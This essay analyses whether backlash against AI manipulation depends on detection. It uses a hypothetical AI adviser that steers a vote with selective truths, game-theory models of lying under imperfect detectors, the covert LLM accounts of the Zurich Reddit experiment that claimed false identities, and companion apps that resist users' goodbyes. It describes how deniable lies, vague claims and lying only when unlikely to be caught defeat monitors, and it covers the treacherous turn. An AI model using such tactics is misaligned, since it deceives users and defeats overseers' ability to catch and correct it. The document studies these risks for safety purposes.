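# Whether backlash against AI manipulation depends on overseers being able to detect it

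## The argument that manipulation is costly only when it can be found out

AI systems that advise people about money, health, work and politics can also steer them. AI safety researchers worry that a capable system with aims of its own would use this influence to win support for itself. One hopeful answer is that an advanced AI would do better to earn trust honestly, because people who discover that they have been manipulated withdraw their trust, complain and punish the manipulator. A sceptic can agree that people react this way but reply that they must first discover the manipulation.

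Suppose a city gives its residents an AI adviser for questions about schools, permits and taxes. The council then calls a vote on letting the adviser run the city's budget, and training happens to have given the adviser a tendency to push for a yes. It never states a falsehood. It tells a parent that school waiting lists fell in the year the city adopted it, but not that they also fell in neighbouring towns. It tells a shopkeeper that permits now arrive in four days, but not that the council halved the paperwork that spring. Residents who would have voted no change their minds. If they find out how the adviser persuaded them, it could lose the vote, and residents could stop believing even its honest answers. The council could also cancel the contract, and the developer could retrain the system or shut it down.

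### What counts as manipulation

Every sentence the adviser wrote was true, so it may be unclear whether it did anything wrong. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, offers a test that judges a statement by its effect on the person who hears it, rather than by whether it is true. The test relies on what he calls semi-ideal conditions. A person is in semi-ideal conditions for a question or choice when she has seen all the available relevant information and had enough time to think, considering its difficulty. "Available" means available to humanity at large, for instance on the public internet. Tarsney does not assume that she draws the right conclusions, or even that she reasons well. He keeps the standard this low so that experimenters could put real people in roughly these conditions and see what they conclude, without first settling what is rational or good.

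Tarsney calls a statement deceptive about a question if it tends to move the hearer's beliefs further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. It is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions. Suppose the parent is 50% confident that the adviser would improve the budget, and would settle on 60% with all the facts and a free week. A message that lowers her confidence to 40% misleads her. So does one that raises it to 90%, because it leaves her 30 points from 60% when she started only 10 points away. If she would otherwise have voted no, a message manipulates her vote when it tends to make her vote yes even though she would consider that the worse option under semi-ideal conditions.

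Tarsney reserves "deceptive" for beliefs and "manipulative" for choices. Ordinary usage is looser, and one broad word is easier to work with, so here "manipulation" means influence that leads people away from the beliefs or choices they would endorse if well informed and thinking clearly, even if it uses only true statements. Deception is manipulation that works by causing a false belief. The city's adviser deceives the parent if she ends up wrongly believing that it shortened the waiting lists.

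The parent is a target, the person or AI agent the manipulator is trying to influence. An overseer is anyone or anything in a position to catch manipulation and respond to it, such as a developer, an auditor, a regulator, a court, a journalist, a monitoring model, or the residents acting together. Detection happens when someone correctly identifies an instance of manipulation. Exposure is detection with enough evidence that other people believe it and act on it. Backlash is the negative consequences of exposure, such as lost trust, lost users, legal action, retraining or shutdown.

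Overseers would have less to prove under Tarsney's account, which requires no intention to mislead. He leaves intention out partly because it is so controversial whether AI systems have intentions at all, and partly because the harm is the same either way. The talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* instead defines deception as a capability to misinform a user "deliberately and strategically". A journalist using that definition would have to establish something about the adviser's purposes, whereas under Tarsney's she would only have to show how its messages affected the residents. The residents might well be less angry, though, if they thought the adviser had misled them unintentionally.

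Even that is hard to show. A direct measurement would compare what people believe before talking to the system, what they believe afterwards, and what they endorse under the closest achievable approximation of semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney estimates that this would take at least thousands of hours of human work for a single model. Some cases would remain unclear however much work was done. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) warns that there may be "no bright line" between rational and manipulative persuasion, and its example is the selective use of facts, which is what the city's adviser does. Much of the research literature uses "persuasion" for both, and the paper cites Beth Barnes's 2021 work on AI persuasion as one example. So even an overseer with the full transcript could face disagreement about whether it shows manipulation.

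### The argument in steps

With these terms the sceptic's reply runs as follows.

1. An AI system can gain influence by manipulating people.
2. The main cost of doing so is backlash.
3. Backlash comes only after exposure.
4. Exposure needs an overseer who can detect the manipulation and show it to others.
5. So where no overseer can do that, manipulation loses its main cost, and the fear of backlash gives the system no reason to prefer honesty.

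Step 1 comes in stronger and weaker forms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a very strong version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, he lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, because it could help the AI escape human control and win support. A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with this superpower could out-persuade all its overseers put together. They might still catch it sometimes, since detecting manipulation and manipulating people are different skills.

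There are reasons to doubt the strong form. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the argument that AI threatens human existence, describes a possible future in which people are not much more manipulable than they are now and soon develop much stronger resistance to much better advertisements. Tarsney makes a similar point about clever humans: Plato failed to win Syracuse over to the kind of government he describes in the *Republic*, and Einstein had no more luck talking the world out of nuclear weapons. But step 1 requires only that the city's adviser win a few thousand votes, which does not take superhuman powers of persuasion.

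Steps 3 and 4 are close to true by definition, because backlash is the harm a manipulator suffers after exposure, and exposure includes detection. Any doubt about the argument therefore concerns step 2, specifically whether manipulation can also harm the manipulator when nobody finds out.

Manipulation may be unattractive even when no one can detect it, because it takes more effort. Tarsney argues that it is generally easier to lead someone towards the view she would reach on reflection than away from it. Leading her towards it requires only giving her the information and some time, whereas a manipulator has to work against her natural tendencies and may have to hope that she never comes across certain facts. Anyone who resorts to falsehoods must also keep them consistent with one another, as true statements already are. He adds that most scams fool only a tiny fraction of their targets,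 and that there is far more money in selling people things they really want. The extra effort is a real disadvantage, but part of it still comes from the risk of detection, since a liar has to keep the story straight in case someone notices a slip. The rest presumably shrinks as the manipulator gets more skilful.

Grace identifies a disadvantage for AI systems that looks more damaging to the argument. People do not understand AI systems well enough to be sure of their values, which gives them a reason to hand work to someone or something else, even if the AI would have done it just as well. In one of her scenarios, AI systems are very persuasive but gain little power because people broadly understand the systems' goals. The systems own no property, cast no votes and receive no pay. Their power stays limited without anyone having to catch a particular system in a particular act of manipulation.

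General suspicion of this kind can only partly substitute for backlash against detected manipulation. If people cannot tell an honest system from a manipulative one, they will withhold trust from both, and losing trust equally gives neither a reason to change its behaviour. Suspicion does give honest systems, and the companies that sell them, a reason to become easier to check. Manipulation by a system that people can check would be discovered, so this route to honesty also depends on detection.

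A third possibility is that the residents dislike what the adviser does with the budget and remove it, without ever learning that it steered them into the vote. But this punishes poor budgeting, so an adviser that manipulated its way into the job and then did it tolerably would go unpunished. Step 2 still holds if we amend it slightly, to the claim that backlash is the main penalty that manipulators face and honest systems do not.

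### Three things "depends on detection" might mean

The claim that backlash depends on detection could mean that backlash requires detection, that detection is enough to cause backlash, or that the prospect of detection alone deters manipulation. Any of these could be true without the others, and the sceptic and the optimist rely on different ones for their arguments.

The five steps assume that backlash requires detection. This is false if it is meant to cover every kind of public anger, since people sometimes punish a system for an honest interaction that they wrongly judge manipulative. The sceptic can concede this, because the argument requires only that manipulators fare no worse than honest systems when overseers cannot tell them apart, which is hard to dispute.

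It is much less plausible that detection is sufficient for backlash. A resident may recognise the adviser's manipulation but be unable to convince the neighbours, or the neighbours may believe it and not care. Tarsney points out that law and custom already tolerate a lot of mild deception, as when a carmaker advertises its safety award without mentioning that a competitor won a more credible one. He also rejects the idea that manipulation has to be covert, since advertising and political messages can work on people who know what the messages are for.

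Detection may also come too late. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's book, describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, increasingly so as it gets smarter, and strikes once it is strong enough. It might conceal a plan its makers would hate until no one could resist. Everyone would then learn the truth, but the AI would face no consequences. This doesn't weaken the sceptic's argument, because detection without backlash is another way for manipulation to go unpunished.

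The optimist's best argument is that a system might hold back because someone could catch it, even if no one ever does. Holden Karnofsky discusses this possibility in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. If researchers change how they train an AI and then see fewer deceptive incidents, the AI may have become less deceptive, better at deceiving, or better at working out when it would get caught, so that it deceives only when it expects to get away with it. Karnofsky thinks this last outcome could be useful if auditors covered enough real situations to catch deception much of the time, but he warns that such good behaviour may not outlast human control.

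He calls the difficulty the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while officials caught and disqualified many of his competitors for doping. Investigators did not establish that Armstrong had doped throughout his career until more than five years after his last win. Testing existed all along, but it did not deter him because he had an unusually sophisticated way of hiding what he took.

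Deterrence therefore works only if the chance of being caught is high enough to make manipulation not worthwhile. It also assumes that the manipulator considers consequences. If a company trains an assistant on customer approval, the assistant could learn to flatter customers into bad decisions without planning to do so. The prospect of an audit would not restrain such a system. Overseers could still retrain it, but they would have to detect the problem first.

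### Where the argument comes from

Bostrom, Karnofsky, Grace and Tarsney each supply parts of this argument, but none of them sets out all five steps in the works discussed here. Tarsney comes closest. He expects people to want to shut down any agent of near-human ability that they know is pursuing badly misaligned goals. He infers that the most threatening systems are those that can conceal their goals, and he names deception and manipulation as an important way to pursue such goals covertly. He also links detection to a loss of credibility. He concludes that people should build "defensive systems", AI systems that flag misleading statements and add the missing context. He does not conclude that an AI loses little by manipulating people undetectably.

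Bostrom describes the motive for hiding until it is safe to stop, and Karnofsky describes a system whose honesty varies with its chances of getting caught. Grace provides much of the support the optimist needs. She says even particularly evil people mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable because it is not in their interests, and she lists allies and "evident trustworthiness" among the things besides intelligence that bring power. But she thinks such incentives probably work for a narrower range of values when the agent is more capable.

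That qualification concerns the capability gap, the difference in ability between a manipulating system and whoever is trying to catch it. The gap could grow so wide that overseers no longer recognise manipulation when they see it. Manipulation may be easier to detect when a system deals with more people, since each additional target might notice something and complain. Conversations with an AI can also leave a written record, so the parent and the shopkeeper could compare their transcripts and see what the adviser told each of them.

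## How the chance of being caught sets the price of manipulation

A manipulator that weighs consequences has to consider what it gains if it gets away with manipulation, what it loses if it doesn't, and how likely exposure is. Call these G, L and q, and measure G and L against what the manipulator would have had by staying honest. Suppose first that exposure also cancels the gain, as when the council annuls a vote that the adviser swung. Then the manipulator gains G with probability 1 − q and loses L with probability q, so manipulation pays on average when

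(1 − q)G > qL, or equivalently q < G/(G + L).

The deterrence threshold, G/(G + L), is the chance of being caught above which manipulation is no longer worthwhile. If control of the budget is worth 1 to the city's adviser and it would lose 9 in a backlash, the threshold is 1/10. The adviser then does better to manipulate only if it expects to be caught less than 10% of the time.

Sometimes exposure comes too late to overturn the vote. The adviser then keeps G even if it is caught, so manipulation benefits it on average when G > qL, or q < G/L. With the same numbers, this threshold is about 11%. It is close to the threshold for an adviser that forfeits its gain because L is so much larger than G. If L equaled G, the threshold would be 50% for an adviser that forfeits its gain and 100% for one that keeps it. An AI that nobody can punish any more, like the one in Bostrom's treacherous turn,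 has an L of zero, so no chance of exposure, however high, will deter it.

The q in these formulas is the chance of exposure, which can be much lower than the chance of detection. If a monitoring model spots 30% of the adviser's manipulative messages but the council believes only a third of its reports, q is 10%. The manipulator acts on its own estimate of q, so a system that underestimates q may manipulate when it would do better not to, and overseers can deter one that overestimates q with audits they rarely carry out.

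False alarms raise the detection rate needed to deter manipulation. If overseers wrongly punish an honest adviser with probability r, the adviser loses rL on average by being honest, and manipulation is the better strategy whenever q < (G + rL)/(G + L). With G = 1, L = 9 and a 5% false alarm rate, overseers need to catch 14.5% of manipulation rather than 10%. If they punish honest and manipulative advisers equally often, so that r = q, manipulation is the better strategy at any q below 1.

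### When better detection produces more lying

So far q has affected only whether the adviser manipulates. But the adviser can also adjust how often it manipulates, and its listeners can adjust how much they believe. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) studies a case where these adjustments completely cancel out the benefit of a lie detector.

Their model has a sender, who knows whether some state of the world is good or bad, and a receiver, who has to decide whether to act. Here the sender is the adviser, who knows whether its budget plan is good, and the receiver is a resident. She starts out thinking there is a 1/3 chance that the plan is good, and will vote yes if her confidence reaches 1/2. She wants to vote yes only if the plan is good, but the adviser wants a yes either way. Before learning whether the plan is good, the adviser commits to how often it will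 say "good" or "bad" in each case, and the resident knows these frequencies. A detector flags each false statement with probability q and never flags a true one.

With no detector, an adviser that always told the truth would win the vote 1/3 of the time. One that always said "good" would never win, because its message would carry no information and the resident would still see only a 1/3 chance that the plan is good. The adviser does best by saying "good" whenever the plan is good and in half of the cases where it is bad. True claims of "good" then occur in 1/3 of all cases, and false ones in half of the remaining 2/3, which is also 1/3. A resident who hears "good" is therefore 50% confident that the plan is good, which is just enough for a yes vote because the model assumes the resident votes yes when evenly split. The adviser wins 2/3 of the time.

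If a detector flagged a quarter of lies and the adviser still lied in half of the bad cases, an unflagged "good" would be true 57% of the time. That is more than the 50% the resident requires, so the adviser can lie more. If it lies in 2/3 of the bad cases, three quarters of those lies go unflagged, so the resident hears an unflagged lie in half of the bad cases, as before. An unflagged "good" is then true 50% of the time, and the adviser still wins 2/3 of the time. In general, if the detector flags a share q of lies, the adviser's best lying rate is 1/(2(1 − q)). This rate reaches 100% when q is 0.5, and even then the adviser wins exactly as often as it did with no detector.

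The resident doesn't benefit from this. She votes correctly 2/3 of the time at every detection rate up to 0.5, the same as if she ignored the adviser and always voted no.

At q = 0.5 the adviser already lies about every bad plan. Above that it can't lie about them more often, so better detection starts to hurt it. At q = 0.75 it would win half the time by always saying "good". It can raise that to 53% by also lying about good plans, calling them "bad" about half the time. The detector usually flags this lie, so the resident learns that the plan is good. Enough of these lies go unflagged that even after an unflagged "bad" she thinks the plan has a 50% chance of being good. With a perfect detector the adviser wins only when the plan is good.

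This depends on Min and Ederer's explicit assumption that the sender does not mind being caught. A sender whose lie is flagged loses only that one vote, which it would also have lost by being honest, so L is zero and the deterrence threshold is 100%. Min and Ederer add that a sender who did mind would face a further trade-off, which would largely work against their result.

Some real liars seem to have little to lose from being caught. Min and Ederer give the example of politicians, citing research by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which fact-checks had minimal effects on how voters judged a candidate. But Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, cite two studies that found less lying under fact-checking, which suggests that politicians do mind. Their own model also shows why correcting the record may not be enough to deter lying. If an inspection reveals the truth, the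 receiver acts on it, and the liar ends up where honesty would have left him, so he loses nothing by trying. He has more to fear from an inspection that reveals only that he lied, because the receiver may then think worse of him than the truth would justify.

### Putting the backlash back in

It is easy to add a penalty to the example. Let each vote be worth 1 to the adviser and each flagged lie cost it L. If it lies in a fraction x of the bad cases, its average payoff is

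1/3 + (2/3)x[(1 − q) − qL].

The first term is what the adviser wins honestly. The bracket is the value of a single lie, which is positive only when q is below 1/(1 + L), the deterrence threshold with G = 1. The adviser lies as much as the resident's scepticism allows when q is below this threshold, and does not lie when q is above it. The results for L = 9 are as follows.

| Chance that a lie is flagged | Lying rate in bad cases, no penalty | Votes won, no penalty | Lying rate in bad cases, L = 9 | Votes won, L = 9 |
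|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 67% | 50% | 67% |
| 5% | 53% | 67% | 53% | 67% |
| 25% | 67% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| 75% | 93% | 53% | 0% | 33% |

At a 5% chance of being caught, the adviser behaves as before, although penalties reduce its average payoff from 0.67 to 0.51. Lying stops at 10%. A detector that flags 25% of lies makes the adviser completely honest when the adviser cares a lot about being caught, but is no use to the resident when the adviser doesn't care.

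The drop is this sudden because every lie in the example is the same size. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) lets the sender choose how much to exaggerate, and each extra bit of exaggeration hurts him more than the last. The harm can come from penalties after detection, the work of falsifying evidence, or a plain dislike of lying. Reports come close to the truth when lying hurts the sender a lot, and almost everyone exaggerates heavily when it hurts little. Some dishonesty always remains, because receivers expect exaggeration and discount for it, so a sender who told the plain truth would look worse than he is. Nobody can claim more than the top of the scale, so the highest claims bunch together and receivers cannot distinguish between the senders who make them. If Kartik is right about how people lie, raising q or L will shrink the city adviser's exaggerations well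 before it removes them, and overseers should not expect a clean break at 10%.

### Senders who cannot commit

Min and Ederer's sender also has the unusual power to fix its lying rate in advance and stick to it. This assumption defines what economists call Bayesian persuasion. The main alternative is cheap talk, in which messages are free to send and bind no one. *Information Bargaining* (2025) explains that a receiver in cheap talk does not know beforehand how the sender will turn facts into messages. Detection works much better against a cheap-talk sender, even with no outside penalty.

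Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas analysed such a case in a 2018 paper, *Communication with Detectable Deceit*. Suppose the plan's quality can be anything from 0 to 1, and the adviser wants residents to rate it as highly as possible. According to Sadakane and Tam's summary, advisers with moderate or excellent plans tell the truth, and those with the worst plans lie and claim excellence. If an adviser with a middling plan exaggerated and the detector flagged its claim, residents would assume the plan was among the worst, since they expect only advisers with the worst plans to lie. That risk deters advisers with middling plans but not those with the worst, for whom a flag reveals only the truth. Min and Ederer point out that better detection reduces lying in this model, the reverse of their own finding. They also note that Dziuda and Salas needed two assumptions about how people interpret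 unexpected events to single out one equilibrium.

*Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) gives a still more optimistic result. In its model, full honesty can be an equilibrium even when the receiver catches very few lies. The receiver wants to take the action that exactly matches the truth, and the sender wants a slightly higher one, by an amount called the bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the action they wanted and the action taken.

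With a bias of 0.1, the reasoning is close to the deterrence formula, G/(G + L). An honest sender loses 0.1 squared, or 0.01, so a perfectly judged lie gains her at most 0.01 (G). If the receiver catches a lie, he assumes the worst and moves to the far end of the scale from the claim, which is at least half the scale away. The sender then loses about 0.25, or about 0.24 more than if she had been honest (L). The formula therefore gives 0.01/0.25, or 4%. Balbuzanov's exact formula gives a lower limit of 4.2%, and honesty holds when the chance of detection is between that and about 98%. Above that range, a sender can lie in order to be caught, when the receiver's extreme reaction happens to be what she wants. This upper limit disappears if senders may make vague statements.

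Weak detection is enough only because the conflict of interest is so mild. At a bias of 0.2 the receiver has to catch at least 20% of lies, and above 0.25 no detection rate below 100% supports full honesty if senders must make precise claims. The threat that keeps senders honest is also rather artificial. A receiver who catches someone inflating a claim must conclude that the truth is at the opposite extreme, and he never has cause to reconsider because nobody lies in the honest equilibrium. A resident might more naturally conclude that the adviser had exaggerated a little. In any case, the city's adviser wants a yes whatever the plan is like. Dziuda and Salas, and Min and Ederer, model this kind of adviser, and in their models full honesty cannot be an equilibrium without an outside penalty.

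These models take the detection rate as given. Sadakane and Tam instead let the receiver choose when to pay for a check, and in their model lying can't be eliminated. If nobody lied, checking would waste money, the receiver would stop, and people would have a reason to lie again. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, the checks cost exactly as much as the information they produce is worth, so the whole benefit comes from deterring lies. A council that judged its auditors by the lies they uncovered would therefore undervalue them.

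### Which kind of sender is an AI?

A deployed AI model resembles the committed sender in one respect, because its developer fixes its parameters after training and the same model, with the same habits, talks to every resident. If training rewarded the model for votes won on average, it would push the model towards whatever mixture of truth and lies won the most votes overall, which is also what Min and Ederer's sender looks for.

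But commitment also requires the receiver to know the sender's policy. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel, 2026) defines it as a setting in which the sender announces its policy and the receiver chooses her response knowing that the sender will not depart from it. Residents don't know the adviser's policy, so they have to guess how often it lies. If they guess too low and believe every unflagged statement while the detector catches a quarter of lies, the adviser can lie in every bad case and win 83% of the time, compared with 67% when they know its policy. If they guess too high, they ignore even an honest adviser. Residents could learn the policy from published measurements of the model's behaviour, provided that it behaves the same way when nobody is measuring it.

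That proviso matters because a fixed policy can still be conditional. The adviser's rule might be to lie only where it is unlikely to be caught, as in Karnofsky's example. Overseers would then learn little from their average detection rate. Suppose they catch 2% of lies in half of the conversations and 38% in the other half. The average is 20%, twice the threshold for G = 1 and L = 9, but the adviser can lie freely in the first half and be honest in the second.

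Developers also update their models, so commitment may hold only some of the time. Min and Ederer model this by letting the sender's announced policy bind with some probability and leaving the sender free otherwise. In the example with a prior of 1/3 and a threshold of 1/2, the sender can fully offset a detector that catches a quarter of lies as long as its policy binds at least a third of the time. If the policy binds exactly a third of the time, residents benefit as detection improves from nothing towards 25%, lose the whole benefit at 25%, and gain nothing more until detection passes 50%. This happens because a sender facing very poor detection is not credible enough to persuade anyone that the plan is good. A somewhat better detector makes the sender just credible enough to be believed, and the sender then uses that credibility to lie.

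The committed sender is therefore a fair model of an AI whose behaviour outsiders have measured and published, while cheap talk better fits one they know little about. The choice of model matters much less if the backlash is large, because above the deterrence threshold a lie isn't worth the risk, with or without commitment, even if the resident would believe every unflagged word. The optimist should worry less about which game the AI is playing than about whether L is large and whether anyone can flag what the AI does.

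### Lies that nobody can prove

The city's adviser never states a falsehood, so a detector that flags false statements would never flag it. Min and Ederer consider a similar way to avoid detection in an extension of their model. The adviser could say "the plan is either good or bad", which is always true, whenever the plan is good and in half of the cases where it is bad. In the other half, it would admit that the plan is bad. A resident who hears the vague statement is again 50% confident that the plan is good, and the adviser wins 2/3 of the time. Even a perfect detector and a large penalty for lying make no difference, because the adviser never lies.

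Outright lies can also be safe if they are deniable, meaning that the facts that emerge later are compatible with them and the deceived party cannot prove they were lies. In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2021) used an experiment to test whether people switch to deniable lies when their reputation is at stake.

The participants were mostly students in Lyon, 162 of them in the two main versions of the experiment. Half played project managers and half played investors. In each round, a manager privately saw three cards, each with a 50% chance of showing a star, and told an investor how many stars there were. The investor could then keep her 100 tokens or invest them. The computer revealed one of the three cards to both players. If the investor had invested, she received 300 tokens for a star or 30 for a blank card. The manager earned 230 tokens if the investor invested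 and 30 if she didn't, whatever the card showed, so a manager with no stars had an incentive to hide it.

The revealed card determines which lies the investor can catch. If the manager announced three stars and the card is blank, he lied. If he announced one or two, either card is possible, so the investor can't be sure whether he lied. In one version of the experiment, the computer gave each manager a new investor every round. In the other, each pair stayed together for all 27 rounds, so a manager who lost his investor's trust had to keep playing with that investor. The table shows how often managers who lied at least once told each lie, as a share of the occasions when they could have told it.

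| Lie | Chance that the card exposes it | New partner each round | Same partner throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcing three stars with none | 100% | 27.9% | 1.4% |
| Announcing three stars with one | 67% | 30.7% | 2.5% |
| Announcing three stars with two | 33% | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| Deniable lies, such as announcing two stars with none or one | 0% | 52.1% | 46.7% |

Reputation almost eliminated the riskiest lies and more than halved the least risky detectable ones. The small fall in deniable lies could easily be due to chance. Tergiman and Villeval also counted the managers who followed a purely deniable strategy, announcing three stars only when they had three and otherwise telling only lies the card could not expose. Their share rose from 8.6% with changing partners to 47.4% with fixed ones, where they earned about 18% more than the other managers.

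The managers were right to be careful, because investors in fixed pairs invested only 16% of the time in the round after they caught a lie, compared with 63% after a blank card that exposed no lie. They were punishing the lie rather than the bad luck. That gap of 47 percentage points in the chance of a 200-token bonus cost the manager about 94 tokens in the next round alone. Refusing to invest also cost the investors, since investing returned 165 tokens on average even for someone with no information. When partners changed every round, a caught lie had no clear effect on whether the investor backed the next manager.

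Tergiman and Villeval conclude that people "simply hide their lies better" when they have a reputation to protect. Their figures suggest that the threat of losing an investor also turned some lies into honest reports, as well as pushing managers towards lies they could deny. Untrue announcements fell from 50.4% of the total when partners changed to 30.5% in fixed pairs. Managers with no stars admitted it 30% of the time when partners changed and 57% of the time in fixed pairs. This honesty may not have been stable. In fixed pairs, the frequency of deniable lies rose from 36% in the first nine rounds to 55% in the last nine, perhaps because managers were learning what they could get away with.

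The experiment is simple, with human liars, small sums and no penalty beyond losing one investor, but it bears quite directly on step 5 of the sceptic's argument. It varied the chance of exposure from one lie to another while keeping the liar, the victim and the possible punishment the same. Backlash sharply reduced lying where investors could prove the lie, but had no clear effect where they couldn't. An AI adviser has many more ways to mislead people deniably than a manager with three cards, including selective truths like the ones about waiting lists and permits.

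Even deniable lies left evidence over 27 rounds, because a manager who announced two stars nearly every time was claiming a very unlikely run of luck, and investors could see past announcements on their screens. Tergiman and Villeval tested whether investors withdrew from managers whose announcements departed from the expected odds, and found little sign that they did. Investors did become less willing over time to act on a two-star announcement, so they may have grown suspicious without being able to tell which managers had lied or when.

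## How people react before and after manipulation is revealed

Investors in Tergiman and Villeval's experiment mainly punished lies they could prove. Step 3 of the sceptic's argument similarly claims that backlash against AI systems comes only after exposure. An experiment on the discussion site Reddit comes close to a real-world test of this claim, because people read the same comments first without knowing that AI had written them and later with a full explanation.

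### The Zurich experiment

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards its author a point called a delta. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich joined these debates through accounts whose comments were the work of large language models, and told nobody. They described the method in an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*

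Their system randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as inferred by another model from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on delta-winning comments wrote the replies. The system drafted 16 replies to each post, a model selected one through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

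Sources disagree about the size of the experiment, partly because they count different things. The extended abstract reports 1,061 posts that received a comment. *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) gives the moderators' figure of about 1,700 comments, while The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. The archive the moderators later released holds 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026). The experiment's researchers said they had started with 34 accounts.

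The personalised replies earned deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17%, and those modelled on successful comments 9%, compared with 3% for human commenters. These results may overstate how persuasive the models were. The researchers dropped every post that later disappeared from the forum, leaving 478 of the 1,061, and The Decoder's totals imply that only about 8% of all comments earned a delta. Alpert and Adams (2025) add in *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person’* that the study had no controls for bots, so some of the posters who changed their minds may have been language models.

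Within two weeks, Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of the 34 accounts, which hid their comments from everyone else without telling the account holder. The other 13 continued for months, posting about 10 to 15 comments a day by the researchers' count, in a forum that receives about 7,000 a day. According to the extended abstract, users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had not known about the experiment either. Its systems had presumably recognised the accounts as fake without anyone at Reddit realising what they were for. The bans led to no complaint, investigation or public warning.

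The researchers disclosed the manipulation themselves. They wrote to the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished collecting data, as they had planned from the start. The moderators filed an ethics complaint and asked the university for an apology and for the results to stay unpublished. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but it considered the risks minimal and thought that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The matter stayed largely private until 26 April, when the moderators told the forum's members all this in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025).

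The reaction was much stronger once the members knew. They wrote about 1,500 comments under the post, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. Within days Reddit had banned the remaining accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the research team. The researchers decided not to publish. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) reports that one of them wrote to a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

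The moderators had a confession and a list of accounts in March. By the end of April the evidence had hardly changed, but millions of people could now see it. The university says the researchers voluntarily gave up publication, but they had refused to do so while the dispute was private. The case supports the sceptic on step 3 and suggests that the size of the backlash depends on who learns of the manipulation. The backlash came too late to stop the experiment, though. The abstract of *How Far Did They Go?* describes the study as halted by the backlash, but the body of the paper says it had already ended.

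Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the released comments. In 43% of them, the account claimed an identity or experience of its own, in 46% it referred to the identity of the person it was answering or of some other group, and in 67% it did at least one of these. Accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A reader who gave extra weight to the supposed victim's testimony did so because they falsely believed it came from a victim, so this was deception even if the argument it supported was sound.

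These lies were also deniable while the accounts stayed anonymous, because a reader could not prove from a single comment that its author was not a rape survivor. When the researchers confessed, they proved that thousands of words of this testimony were false. A manipulator that wanted to keep its influence would not have confessed.

The anger had several causes, however, so it is hard to tell how much of it was about manipulation. The researchers had experimented on people without their consent, broken the forum's rules and mined users' posting histories. Members might have been nearly as angry about honest comments secretly written by AI.

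### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Targets can also react to manipulation they notice themselves, before anyone proves it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied this in apps that offer an AI friend or partner. Companies that make these apps generally earn more when people talk for longer, and users often say goodbye before they leave, which gives the app a chance to keep them talking.

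For the audit, GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six popular apps. Two coders classified the replies to the goodbyes. On five of the apps, 37.4% of these replies used at least one manipulative tactic, and the share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on mental health, and none of its replies did.

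De Freitas and colleagues then ran experiments with more than 3,300 US adults to measure the tactics' benefits and drawbacks. In one, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and sent it a farewell. It answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit, and they could then leave or keep chatting. All five manipulative replies kept people longer. People sent an average of 0.23 further messages after the friendly goodbye, compared with 3.6 after "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing". The paper reports that engagement increased by up to 14 times, though these averages imply about 16.

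Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages that all five tactics produced, as people wrote back to object. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In 250 conversations where people replied to a manipulative farewell, three quarters of them repeated that they wanted to go. Many were polite, even when the chatbot had pretended to grab them by the arm. A further experiment with 1,160 people found that "one more thing" worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one.

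To measure the harm to the company, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a short exchange with an invented app and asked how they would respond. The table shows their answers, on scales from 0 to 100, alongside how long people in the earlier experiment stayed in the chat after saying goodbye.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent after it | Intent to quit the app | Intent to criticise it to others | Company deserves to be sued |
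|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or friendly goodbye | 16 | 46 | 35 | 17 |
| Offering "one more thing" | 98 | 43 | 36 | 17 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 48 | 39 | 16 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 60 | 52 | 20 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 70 | 62 | 31 |
| Grabbing the user by the arm | 63 | 74 | 67 | 37 |

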